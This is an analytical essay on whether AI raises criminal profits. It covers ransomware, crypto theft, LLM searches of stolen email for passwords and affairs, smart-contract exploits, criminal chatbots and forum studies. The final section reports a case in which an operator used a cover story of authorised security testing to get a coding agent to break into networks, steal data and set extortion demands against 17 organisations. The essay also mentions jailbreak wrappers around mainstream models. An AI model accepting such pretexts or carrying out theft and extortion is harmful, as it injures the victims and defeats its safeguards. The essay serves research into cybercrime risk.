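The number of attacks is less certain than the amount of money. Researchers mostly count victims named on leak sites, where groups publish stolen data mainly to pressure those who haven't paid. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Chainalysis found that the share of victims who paid fell from 63% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. At those rates, a group that attacked 100 organisations each year would have 37 left to name in 2024 and 71 in 2025, so the number of named victims can almost double without any more attacks. Groups also invent victims, as 0APT did.

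The counts rose further in 2026. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted 2,830 named victims in the third quarter, the highest quarterly total on record. At least some of these attacks were apparently older, including most of those by a group called DeadLock, which named the victims in one batch in July. GuidePoint's separate count for the quarter was also a record, at 2,760.

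Check Point counted 117 ransomware groups that named at least one victim, 42 of them for the first time. The top ten groups' share of named victims fell from 71% in the first quarter to 49% in the third. Starting a ransomware group has evidently become easier, or at least more popular, but staying in business is still hard. For example, a newcomer called Orova named 35 victims in August and two in September. AI may have helped some of these groups to start, but we can't tell from these counts.

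The rise in the median payment is also hard to interpret. By Chainalysis's figures, it more than quadrupled in a year, from about $12,700 in 2024. Groups may have demanded more or chosen larger targets. But the median would also have risen, without anyone paying more than before, if the victims who stopped paying were mostly small ones.

Harm to victims can grow even when attackers' income stays flat. Sophos puts the average cost of recovering from an attack at $1.7 million, more than twice the median ransom. Organisations that refuse to pay still have to rebuild their systems, and people whose records were stolen don't get them back. A model that helped attackers break into 50% more organisations could therefore do a lot of damage even if the attackers earned nothing extra. The difficulty of making money from stolen access limits this harm only if it leads attackers to stop, and the record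 number of active groups suggests that it hasn't yet.

### Stolen cryptocurrency

A thief who controls a cryptocurrency wallet can move the money himself without the owner's consent, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*, reports Chainalysis's estimate that thieves took more than $3.4 billion in 2025, about four times what ransomware groups received. North Korea accounted for roughly 59% of the amount stolen.

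The difficulties come afterwards, because anyone can follow the stolen coins on a public ledger, and an exchange that recognises them can freeze the account that receives them. The issuer of USDT can also freeze the coins themselves, so thieves often try to swap stolen USDT for a coin that has no issuer, such as Bitcoin, before that happens. To spend the money, they usually need someone who will accept coins with a known criminal history, such as a launderer from one of the guarantee marketplaces.

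Bloomberg Government reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, counting the proceeds of every kind of crime. The $3.4 billion in thefts is about 4% of that. A thief with good contacts is therefore unlikely to run out of launderers, although a single theft of several hundred million dollars attracts far more attention than many small ones.

North Korea's large share may reflect its skill at laundering or breaking in, or its ability to wait years for the money. Chainalysis singles out its laundering. If laundering is what sets North Korea apart, a beginner who used AI to carry out the same theft would keep much less of the money.

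### Searching stolen data for something to sell

AI might also help criminals get more out of what they have already stolen. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a simple equation for the value of an attack:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw.

Studying each victim by hand takes a lot of time, so attackers have usually treated all their victims alike. Ransomware attackers encrypt everything and demand money, because nearly everyone wants their files back. A large language model (LLM) could instead raise the profit per victim by reading each victim's files to find whatever that person would pay most to protect.

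Carlini and colleagues tested this on about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of what it flagged was correct. The conventional search cost $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models cost between $60 and $100. On these figures, the model was worth using if each password brought in more than $0.40.

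They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. It connected clues from many messages to work out that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Processing all the emails with this model would have cost several thousand dollars. If the search found only one person worth blackmailing, that person would have had to pay at least that much for the blackmailer to break even.

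This cost has probably fallen a lot. Carlini and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much, which would bring a $3,000 search below $30. Searching audio was already cheap. Another model searched 680 of Enron's recorded calls for at most $15 and found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company.

The language model's searches also worked in other languages. When the researchers translated 1,000 documents, half of which contained passwords, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. The model's count varied by no more than 6% between languages. Attackers could therefore use data they previously had no practical way to read.

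Like ransom, blackmail avoids mules and bank reversals, but it still requires the victim's consent. Evidence of an affair gives the victim a strong reason to pay, but the blackmailer can't prove that he has deleted it, and a victim who pays once may expect to pay again. The low payment rates for stolen company data suggest that these doubts discourage payment, though a frightened individual may be more willing to pay than a company with lawyers. The experiment measured only whether a model could find compromising material, not how many people would pay.

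### An AI model at the bank

In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work inside a logged-in session on the website of a large international bank. They assumed the attacker had already found a flaw that let him run code on the page. The model reliably sent $500 to a specified account, using 11 clicks and seven text entries, and each attempt cost about $3. A researcher passed the model's commands to the browser by hand, but software could easily do this.

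According to a footnote, this would not have worked as a theft because the real bank requires a second confirmation before a customer can send money to a new recipient. A thief who got past that would still need an account to receive the $500, and the bank might reverse the transfer. The model replaced the person who operates the website, and Florêncio and Herley's argument suggests that people who can do that were never scarce.

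Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers can tolerate an unreliable model, because if 10% of attempts fail, they lose only 10% of the value. This is reasonable for searching emails but less convincing for bank transfers, where a clumsy attempt may alert the bank and lead it to freeze a mule account that the gang could have used for a better transfer. If mule accounts are scarce, losing one can cost the gang more than the failed transfer would have brought in.

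They also mention Bitcoin as a recent technology that changed the economics of malware by making illicit payments easier. Ransomware had existed since the 1980s, so part of what had held it back was the difficulty of collecting the money. This supports the view that a new payment method can increase crime more than a new way of breaking in.

### Exploits that pay the attacker directly

Some targets, such as smart contracts, let an attacker take money directly by breaking in. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to rules in its code. Someone who finds a flaw in those rules may be able to make the program send them its funds. The attacker doesn't need anyone to consent to the payment or a money mule to receive it, and no bank can reverse it.

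AI models are already good at exploiting flaws in smart contracts. In December 2025, Anthropic published tests of ten models on simulated blockchains, using 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models produced working exploits for just over half of the contracts. Some of the models may have seen descriptions of the older attacks in training, so this is a weak test of whether they can find new flaws.

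The researchers also had two models search 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws and produced exploits worth $3,694 in total. Running one of the models, GPT-5, on all of the contracts cost $3,476. That left a profit of $218, about 6% of the takings, which a 10% laundering fee would have turned into a loss.

That was a year ago, and models have since become cheaper and more capable. If the same search cost a tenth as much, it would leave a profit of more than $3,300, and a 10% laundering fee would hardly matter. A single flaw in a large contract could also be worth millions. But only one attacker can empty a given contract, and developers can run the same search before they put any money in it. As more people search, the remaining flaws should become harder to find.

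Stealing from smart contracts avoids more of the cash-out limits than any other route here. The thief still has to launder the proceeds and, for some thefts, find a buyer. A contract may hold an obscure token whose price collapses when the thief tries to sell a large amount, so he can receive far less than the listed value.

### Payments that look authorised

In November 2026 the Indian government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned of AI-assisted attacks on financial companies and on technology firms that handle government-linked and supplier payments. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), attackers got into the companies' business systems and altered records or approvals, and the companies' ordinary payment systems then sent the money. No alert went off because the payments appeared to have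 followed normal procedures.

This avoids an important obstacle for the password thief, the second confirmation that the bank requires because it doesn't trust someone who has only a password. In the Indian cases, the instruction came from a system that was already trusted in the payment process. Company payments can also be much larger than the amount a thief could take unnoticed from a consumer's account.

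However, an attacker who alters a record to redirect a payment still needs to control the account that receives it and move the money on before anyone discovers the fraud. Banks can freeze these accounts like any others. Unless the payments were made in a form harder to reverse than a bank transfer, the attackers needed mules, just like the thieves Florêncio and Herley describe, and may have needed more of them because the amounts were larger.

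AI may have helped attackers most by saving time. CERT-In said that in the campaign against Indian financial companies, AI agents cut the time between the break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours. That gives defenders less chance to notice the intrusion before the payment goes out. It doesn't shorten the time they have to recover the payment afterwards, which depends on how often the company checks its payments against its records. CERT-In lists weak checks of this kind among the gaps that attackers exploited.

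CERT-In didn't publish the amounts lost. The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre described the unauthorised transactions as "multi-crore", which means tens of millions of rupees or more, but that doesn't show how much the attackers kept. The warning is good evidence that AI-assisted groups can get large payments sent, but weaker evidence that they needed AI to do it, because criminals were altering payment records and supplier details long before they had AI.

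## What criminals buy and do with AI, as seen on their forums

A warning like CERT-In's covers only attacks that at least partly succeeded. Criminal forums also show offenders trying AI and failing, because their users advertise AI tools, ask for access to them, compare results and complain.

### Chatbots made for criminals

In spring 2023, sellers began to advertise chatbots that would answer requests ChatGPT refused. The best known, WormGPT and FraudGPT, were both on sale by July for around €100 a month. Most of these products were wrappers, meaning the seller put a new name and web page in front of somebody else's model. That model was either a mainstream one with a jailbreak or one with few safeguards.

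*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 study of 212 services mentioned earlier. Of these, 198 were public chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, where anyone can set one up. Only 14 were commercial services, which the researchers found among 13,353 listings from nine markets and forums.

When they tried to buy access, they paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and received nothing. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them. They obtained nine others, two as free samples and seven by paying. Three of their ten payments therefore went to rippers, and at the advertised prices those three would have made up about half of what they spent. Ten purchases are too few to estimate a ripper tax, but other forum users also reported being cheated by the sellers of WormGPT and FraudGPT.

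Lin and colleagues also traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. The last payment arrived on 12 September 2023, although WormGPT's creator had shut it down in August, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026). The payments show that people wanted such a product, but they don't show how many buyers received one.

The researchers sent 31 harmful requests, three times each, to the nine services they had obtained. The table covers the seven priced in dollars.

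| Service | Advertised price | Code that compiled | Phishing emails that were readable and passed a spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | 27% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 67% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | 0% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% |

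Paying more didn't reliably buy better answers, so customers couldn't judge quality by price. Code that compiles may also do nothing useful. When the researchers asked for programs to exploit two known flaws in a piece of call-centre software, the services wrote 50, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Eight of the 22 just printed a description of the flaw.

The phishing material was also worse than what criminals were already using. Lin and colleagues showed 83 people genuine emails, older phishing emails written without AI, and phishing emails from these services. Participants recognised 78% of the AI-written phishing emails as phishing and 69% of the older ones. The figures for websites were 73% and 58%. The AI emails mostly made urgent demands for account details, while many of the older ones tried to start a conversation. The researchers had removed sender addresses and links, which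 people often use to spot a fake, so the test compared only the content.

These results are for 2023 models, and current ones write far better code and emails. The business was still weak in early 2024. When OpenAI retired two old models that January, three of the nine services stopped working, and by March only four were still available.

### A brand that nobody owns

In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) read 163 threads from January to July 2025 on 21 forums, including XSS and Exploit, which are harder to join than most. They found mentions of 27 criminal AI products, but 21 came up only once or twice. Dupont and colleagues conclude that a significant share of such tools were of little use or were scams, and that this discouraged other offenders from trying AI.

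WormGPT was the most mentioned product, two years after it had supposedly closed. Rapid7 found that current products with that name share no code with the original and are often simple wrappers around commercial models. Nobody controls the name WormGPT, so it doesn't deter cheating the way a seller's own nickname does. A ripper can use the name, disappear and leave the next seller with its damaged reputation.

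Even a working product may be poor value. Hughes and colleagues report that people who said they had built one widely reported criminal chatbot admitted on a forum that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak. Buyers also worry about hidden code, as they do with phishing kits. One member of Exploit warned that the seller of an AI tool for making scam calls could have every password it captured sent to himself.

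### Reselling access to mainstream models

Offenders increasingly use the same models as everyone else. In the threads that Dupont and colleagues studied, ChatGPT came up far more often than any criminal product. According to the security company ReliaQuest, much of the underground market sells access to existing models because an effective attack tool is expensive to build and still unreliable.

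Some of this access comes from stolen accounts. Sellers also offer API keys, codes that let a program use a model and bill the key's owner. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a seller who offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The seller was new to the market, but the offer quickly attracted interest and other members endorsed it.

Buyers have several reasons not to subscribe directly. They may want to hide their identity or return after a ban, and Hughes and colleagues found many who kept reaching their usage limits and wanted a cheaper premium account. But a cheaper account may not save them money. In June 2025 a seller on Exploit asked $80 for a Google account with an AI subscription that normally cost $250 a month. The buyer saves money only if the account works for more than about ten days. If three sellers in ten deliver nothing, as in Lin and colleagues' purchases, the accounts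 that are delivered have to work for about two weeks on average for buyers to break even.

Someone who buys a stolen login for an AI model, like someone who buys a stolen bank password, can't tell how many others have bought it or when the owner will notice. But the buyer can use the model straight away, without needing a money mule or worrying that a bank will reverse the transaction.

Scammers on the forums have responded to the demand for AI. In the first half of 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams, mostly fake offers of access to Claude or upgrades to its more expensive plans.

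A resold account gives the buyer the same model, with the same safeguards, as an ordinary subscription. It may be cheaper or more anonymous, but it adds no new capabilities. The theft also harms the account's owner, whatever the buyer does with the model. Rapid7 points out that a company's AI account may contain customer data, source code and legal drafts.

### What 97,895 threads show about skill

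Hughes and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how offenders use AI. They searched the CrimeBB collection for AI-related terms and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025.

They chose about 3,200 of these for close reading: 300 at random, 300 from across the topics software had sorted them into, and 2,603 that a language model had flagged as discussions of AI-assisted coding. About a fifth of the flagged threads turned out to be irrelevant, and the rest tended to be unusually long and detailed. More than 80% of the close reading was therefore of the threads most likely to include people who had succeeded in coding with AI. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

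Beginners on the forums reported little success with criminal chatbots. In threads about these tools, they mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. People who tried the tools often said the code needed an expert to fix it. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices had used such a chatbot to learn hacking or to build something that worked. Ready-made scripts were easier to use, and chatbots were a poor substitute for the company of other hackers, which many newcomers wanted as much as the knowledge.

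Skilled programmers gained more, usually from ordinary chatbots and on ordinary tasks. One had tried ten scripts for summarising his email without success, then asked ChatGPT for one, which worked first time. Most positive accounts were about legitimate jobs and hobbies. Hughes and colleagues found no credible report of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware. When one user explained how to have a model disguise some old malware, another joked that such opponents would leave security analysts with little work.

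Some of the sceptics have a financial stake, however, because people who write malware for a living lose money if customers decide that a chatbot can do it. In one thread that Dupont and colleagues quote, a user argued that malware needs original thinking that AI can't provide, then added that he was "probably trying to protect my job". The reports of novices who failed are better evidence, because those novices had hoped to succeed.

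### Search spam, bots and romance scams

AI made more difference to people running schemes that earn very little per attempt, which were already largely automated. Search spammers, for example, fill websites with text that search engines will rank highly, then earn money from advertising. From 2024 many complained that their income was falling because people were asking chatbots instead of searching, or reading Google's AI summaries without visiting any site.

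Spammers responded by using AI to publish more pages. This can work for one spammer, but if all of them publish ten times as many pages for a shrinking number of readers, the income per page falls even faster. The work also wasn't fully automatic. One spammer said he never let a model write a whole post and only had it expand his own paragraphs. Other users sold AI-written e-books or ran similar schemes, which often brought in no more than a few hundred dollars a week.

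Some spammers now try to influence chatbots' answers. One claimed that his videos made up more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used to answer questions on one subject, though this had not yet brought him any visitors.

People who run fake social media accounts use AI to make the accounts seem more human. They have long varied the timing and content of posts to avoid detection, and language models make the content easier to vary. Hughes and colleagues consider this one of AI's clearest successes on the forums, but running hundreds of accounts still takes considerable skill and manual work.

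Romance scammers use AI to talk to more people at once, to make a few conversations more convincing, and to pass identity checks when they open accounts. People who sell sexual chats while posing as someone else do the same. One seller said in early 2025 that he answered customers in a cloned voice and could fake a video call if someone asked for proof.

Many of them also thought AI was making the business harder, because some potential victims now talked to AI companions instead and others had become suspicious of anyone who might be a bot. Scammers who do badly may, however, find it easier to blame the market than themselves. In Herley's model, these losses would have to be severe to cancel the savings from cheaper conversation. Nobody has measured the losses or the savings.

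Some sellers responded by charging more for a real person. One forum member advised a seller who worked with a real woman to advertise this and raise the price, because customers now expected chatbots or hired staff. If AI makes artificial conversation cheap and common, human conversation can become more valuable, which limits how much work a scammer can profitably automate.

Low earnings don't limit every kind of harm. In 2023 one forum seller offered to make fake nude images of any woman for $1 each. Such images harm the victim just as much if the seller earns little or soon gives up. Hughes and colleagues regard this kind of harassment as more urgent than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

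### Coding assistants become normal

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. From January 2026, they saw forum members adopt coding assistants, especially Claude, on a large scale. These tools write and edit whole programs on request. Most people used them for the general software an illegal business needs, such as websites and administrative tools, rather than for malware. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools.

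The evidence for this change is weaker than for the earlier findings. The researchers read 575 threads for the update, and a language model had selected 548 of them for their relevance to AI coding. A sample chosen this way will contain plenty of AI coding even if most offenders never do any. But the number of threads that mention Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, and that count doesn't depend on the sample.

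Many people finished a project with AI and then said they couldn't make money from it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted coding is now a baseline expectation, so it no longer gives anyone an advantage. Forum members reported falling software prices and less freelance work. In a typical thread about personal finances, some said they did low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income from fraud.

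A programmer who finishes a job in a quarter of the time earns four times as much per hour only if the price stays the same. If everyone works four times as fast, competition may push the price down until the customer gets most of the benefit. So people on a forum can be much more productive and still complain about money. If the customer is another criminal, cheaper software could still increase harm by making that customer's fraud cheaper to run.

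Some users had begun using AI agents, mainly for tedious administration and running bots. The data end before September 2026, when attacks by people using AI agents began to rise.

Hughes and colleagues also changed their conclusions. In the abstract of the workshop version, they deny that criminals were widely using AI as a "skill multiplier" for specialised coding, and suggest that even worrying about "vibercriminals" may overstate the disruption. In the revised version, they still find no major disruption of hacking, but they describe "an intensification and scaling" of cybercrime-as-a-service and say that people with existing skills have adopted AI coding effectively since January.

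AI could also increase crime without criminals using it. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, which summarises the study, reports that many forum members feared losing legitimate IT jobs to AI. If they lose those jobs, some may turn to crime full-time, bringing skills that beginners lack.

### AI-written posts and products

AI is also changing how trade works on the forums. Hughes and colleagues found members using chatbots to write long, bland explanations of basic security topics in order to build a reputation. A history of helpful posts used to require some knowledge, or at least effort. A scammer can now produce one in an afternoon, so buyers can learn less about a seller from it. Records of completed trades are harder to fake this way, so they should become more important.

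Software buyers have a similar problem. When someone uses AI to write a program they don't understand, it may run well in a demonstration and fail months later. Forum users already complain of such failures in their own projects. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) describes a forum user who feared that AI would make the products worse and take money from people who write malware by hand.

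Some sellers advertise that their code is not AI-generated. In April 2025, one on the XSS forum contrasted his program with what he called AI-generated rubbish. On forums for serious programmers, many people say they can recognise AI-written code by its style, but most buyers can't, and a seller can easily lie about whether he used AI. If buyers pay less for all code as a result, skilled programmers have less reason to sell to strangers, as in any market for lemons.

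### Where people on Dread talk about AI

Unlike Hughes and colleagues, who studied forums in general, Sundriyal and colleagues examined where AI comes up in discussions of fraud. In the Dread communities described earlier, they found 1,102 posts and comments that included at least one of 32 AI-related expressions, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" or "WormGPT".

The last column of the table shows how many AI mentions each stage would have if people talked about AI equally often everywhere.

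| Stage | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Expected at the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 193 |
| Stolen data | 102,059 | 96 | 302 |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 506 |
| Identity forgery | 16,645 | 30 | 49 |
| Execution (banks) | 6,467 | 3 | 19 |
| Extraction (laundering) | 11,231 | 5 | 33 |

The two stages closest to the money have eight mentions between them. They would have about 52 at the overall rate, but the hacking community raises that rate. At the rate across the other five stages, they would have about 24, still three times what Sundriyal and colleagues found.

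AI also reached these stages late. The first mention in the banking community came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the laundering community came after 27 months. AI had become routine in the hacking community, where posts about it attracted no more comments than other posts. Among people trading stolen card data, a typical AI post received eight comments, compared with four for other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of novelty.

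This pattern fits the view that AI helps with text and code but does little to help criminals cash out. Lack of exposure to AI seems an unlikely explanation, because the study found that 985 people, more than a quarter of everyone who had posted about laundering, had also posted in the hacking community. Some will have left before ChatGPT appeared, but the rest had probably seen plenty of discussion of AI and rarely thought it worth raising when discussing how to move money.

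However, mentions are an imperfect measure of use. A joke about ChatGPT counts, but a fraudster who has a model write every message to his victims doesn't if he never says so. The list of expressions also leaves out the word "AI" on its own, so someone who writes "I got an AI to do it" may not count either. Because Dread sorts discussion by topic, a person who used AI to get past a bank's checks might ask about it in the hacking community. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether AI has little to offer in the later stages, has yet to reach them, or is already used there by people who don't discuss it.

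### Does silence mean failure?

Both studies infer a lot from what people don't say in public. But someone who has found a profitable use for AI has good reason to keep quiet, because publicity attracts competitors, defenders and the police. Dupont and colleagues add that security analysts posing as criminals write some of the posts that do appear.

Hughes and colleagues still expect any real gains from AI to produce a secondary market in guides and services, because sellers on these forums advertise anything that might bring in customers and anyone who could show a repeatable way to hack with AI would gain prestige. They also point out that search spammers and romance scammers discuss at length how they use AI, and those are the areas where the researchers found it useful.

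Seeing no secondary market is stronger evidence against AI giving hackers a large advantage if such an advantage would probably create a visible market. Suppose you start with a 50% chance that AI gives hackers a large advantage. You expect to see a market with 80% probability if it does, and with 10% probability if it doesn't, since hype might still create one. Seeing no market should then lower your estimate to 18%. But if a large advantage would create a visible market only 30% of the time, your estimate should fall only to 44%.

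The first calculation suits beginners on open forums, who constantly ask for help and boast when something works. The second better fits a closed gang. Forum silence is therefore good evidence that AI had not turned many novices into capable hackers by mid-2026, but weak evidence about what organised groups were doing. Dupont and colleagues found similar doubts on XSS and Exploit, which partly fills this gap, but their data end in July 2025 and members of those forums also keep secrets.

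AI may also need less of a secondary market than the leaked Zeus code did, because a model can help users set up the code it writes. For example, Hughes and colleagues describe forum users asking for bots that could browse online shops like a person. Others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, and no market for such bots developed, which suggests that those agents worked.

The researchers sometimes interpret silence as a sign of success. Discussion of AI-written articles for search spam peaked early and then declined steadily, and they suggest this was because the methods had started to work well. But people had first spent months sharing methods and reporting successes. Hughes and colleagues found no such early period of success for hacking, which makes their interpretation of that silence as failure more convincing.

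By their own test, there were some signs of a secondary market in 2026. They report that people now advertise and look for AI skills on the forums. Since January, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with specialists in using AI, some from people who already recruited programmers and scammers. Falling prices for code also suggest that AI is replacing some of what people used to buy. Neither the offers nor the lower prices show that hacking has become easier. The specialists may mostly write scam messages, and prices may be falling because more unemployed programmers are competing for work.

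### What security companies report

Security companies can see some places that academics can't, including many Telegram channels. They also sell protection against the threats they describe, and claims about criminal use of AI are sometimes exaggerated. Dupont and colleagues cite a 2025 report, from a business school rather than a security company, which claimed that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. Experienced security professionals quickly discredited it.

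The companies' 2026 reports are more restrained than that. Rapid7 says attackers are not embracing fully autonomous AI hacking the way people had expected, and calls many small criminal AI brands "scam-of-the-month" services. Sophos says that only a limited number of offenders have added generative AI to their social engineering tools, and that many of the claims it found are unverified. These statements are more credible because they do little to help the companies sell their products.

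Much of what the companies describe is advertising. In March 2026 an established forum member announced Leak Bazaar, a market for stolen company data that supposedly uses machine learning to discard worthless files and sort the rest for buyers. If it works, it would do commercially what Carlini and colleagues showed in the laboratory. In April another seller offered a new version of Cobalt Strike, a well-known program for controlling hacked computers, that connects to Claude. Sophos tested neither product, and thinks the second mainly adds convenience to an old tool. These advertisements are evidence of what sellers expect buyers to want, but not of whether anyone has used the products successfully.

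Rapid7's main disagreement with the academic studies is about whether AI lowers the skill barrier to cybercrime. Rapid7 holds that it does, while Hughes and colleagues found that AI had done little for novices. They are partly talking about different skills. Most of Rapid7's examples involve phishing messages, translation, scam scripts and forged documents, while most of the failed beginners on the forums were trying to write software. A fraudster who can't write in his victims' language can tell that a model helps as soon as victims start to reply, but a beginner often can't tell what is wrong with a faulty program and has to find someone on a forum who can.

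## AI in place of criminal suppliers

A beginner who has to find an expert on a forum before he can use his program faces a cost that the economist Ronald Coase described in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy each piece of work from one another. He answered that using a market costs more than the price, because the buyer also has to find a seller, agree on terms and check the work. When these extra costs are high enough, it is cheaper to hire somebody and tell them what to do. A firm therefore takes on tasks until organising one more costs as much as buying it from outside.

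Rippers make these transaction costs unusually high in underground markets, so Coase's argument predicts that criminals will form gangs. Herley and Florêncio inferred that successful criminals do. But gang members have to split the profits, any of them can steal from the others or inform on them, and newcomers usually can't join.

If an AI model can write the code, translate the messages or break into the network, a newcomer needs neither the market nor the gang. Dishonest markets used to favour larger groups, but capable models may shift the advantage to people who work alone. This is a serious problem for the friction thesis, because dishonest sellers protect victims only from criminals who still need to buy from them.

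### Uplift where trade works worst

Suppose a fraudster needs a custom program that sellers offer for $100, and a share q of the sellers are rippers, who take the money and deliver nothing. If he keeps buying until a seller delivers, he can expect to spend 100/(1 − q) dollars. If he uses an AI model instead, each attempt costs him $20 in fees and time, and one in four produces a working program, so he can expect to spend $80.

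| Share of rippers (q) | Expected cost from sellers | Expected cost with the model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $111 | $80 | $31 |
| 0.5 | $200 | $80 | $120 |
| 0.8 | $500 | $80 | $420 |

The effect on victims depends on what he would have done without the model. If the fraud brings in $300 after his other costs, he would have bought the program and gone ahead when q is 0.1 or 0.5, so the model makes him richer without adding a victim. When q is 0.8, he would not have gone ahead, so the model adds a fraud that dishonest sellers would have prevented. Custom malware is an obvious candidate for this kind of uplift because strangers have great difficulty trading it.

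The example depends heavily on the success rate of one in four. People who can't judge code are the easiest for rippers to cheat, and they also have trouble with faulty code from a model. If only one attempt in 25 works for a beginner, he can expect to spend $500, which makes the model no better than the worst market in the table. That would fit the complaints from beginners on the forums. But a model doesn't have a ripper's profit motive to supply bad code, and the beginner can use it to test and repair its own work. His success rate should also rise as models improve.

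A criminal who uses a commercial model still depends on a supplier, because the AI company can ban his account. Hughes and colleagues point out that police can also monitor what users do on chatbots. He can avoid both risks by running an open-weight model, or he can buy access from a reseller, but fake offers of reseller access were among the most common new scams on the forums in 2026.

### The stand-alone complex

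Hughes and colleagues describe the "stand-alone complex" as a hypothetical upper limit on how far AI could change cybercrime, not a forecast. In this scenario, somebody packages the services that criminals now buy from one another into software that runs largely by itself. Forum members could then buy the package as a source of passive income. The name comes from the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, in which waves of crime seem to come from nowhere.

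A buyer who got everything from one seller would still have to trust a stranger, but only one. If a fifth of sellers cheat and a fraud needs goods from five of them, the chance that all five deliver is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With a single seller the chance is 80%, even if sellers are no more honest.

The scenario still involves human workers, because makeshift tools break, technology companies respond, and rivals interfere. Hughes and colleagues expect operators to compete for hijacked computers, servers, hosting and ways to receive payments, and they think faster automation would intensify this competition. Routine maintenance would need even less skill than it does now, while people good at directing AI would gain status.

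In the more modest scenario, vibercrime, starting and expanding a criminal business also takes far fewer people, so a lone operator doing the work of a team is consistent with both scenarios. They differ in what happens to the rest of the economy. Under vibercrime, the operator still buys from and sells to the same kinds of people as before.

Up to July 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw only "glimmers" of the stand-alone complex, mostly among people running many social media bots. Their main data, which end in December 2025, contain almost no discussion of using AI agents to set up servers, run booters or cash out.

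### Suppliers that AI can't replace

The table sorts suppliers by what they sell.

| Supplier | What the criminal gets | Can AI replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Working code | Often, if the user can tell whether it works |
| Translator or scriptwriter | Convincing messages | Mostly |
| Intruder | Access to a company's network | Sometimes, mainly where the company has left known weaknesses open |
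| Analyst | Stolen files sorted by value | Mostly |
| Data seller | Particular people's passwords or records | Only by helping to steal them again |
| Hosting provider | Servers that stay online despite complaints | No, though AI can help set them up |
| Money mule | A bank account in a real person's name | No |
| Launderer | Money the criminal can spend | No, though AI can help with the paperwork |

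Hosting providers and mules sell the use of something they control, and they usually accept some legal risk. A model can help a criminal find or deceive them, but it can't replace them.

Cheaper code should also make the suppliers that AI doesn't replace more valuable. If AI triples the number of thieves looking for mule accounts, the people who control the accounts can charge more and take part of the gain from AI. Higher commissions may then attract more mules. How much theft grows depends on how quickly new mules join, which we can't infer from a model's coding ability.

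Extortion needs fewer criminal suppliers than bank fraud because the victim sends the money, so it suits someone who works alone.

### One operator and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the best-known example, in which someone used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in an extortion campaign. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

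The operator used the model to help find targets, break into networks, write malware, sort the stolen files and draft the demands, work that extortion groups often divide among several people. The operator supplied a guide to preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing, but left many decisions to the model, including which data to take and how much to ask for. The operator threatened to publish the victims' data and didn't encrypt their files.

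The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic also mentions some higher ones. It doesn't report any payments. At the 15% payment rate that Coveware found for data theft in 2026, two or three of the 17 victims would have paid, but that rate comes from a different group of victims a year later. An AI company can see what a user asks its model to do, but it can't directly see whether a victim pays.

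The underground market remained an option for the operator. The model drew up what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which included extorting the organisation, blackmailing individuals named in the data, and selling the data to other criminals. To sell the data, the operator would have had to convince buyers that it was real and that nobody else had it.

Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can have the impact of a criminal team. In a Verge interview quoted by OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, made the narrower claim that a sophisticated individual could now do what might otherwise have required a team of sophisticated people. On Klein's account, AI replaced the operator's partners more than the operator's own skill.

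That is plausible, but the case doesn't measure uplift. A skilled intruder could have attacked some of these organisations without AI, or joined an existing group. To estimate the uplift, we would need to know how many victims the same person had reached before, and how many of the 17 would have escaped attack without AI.

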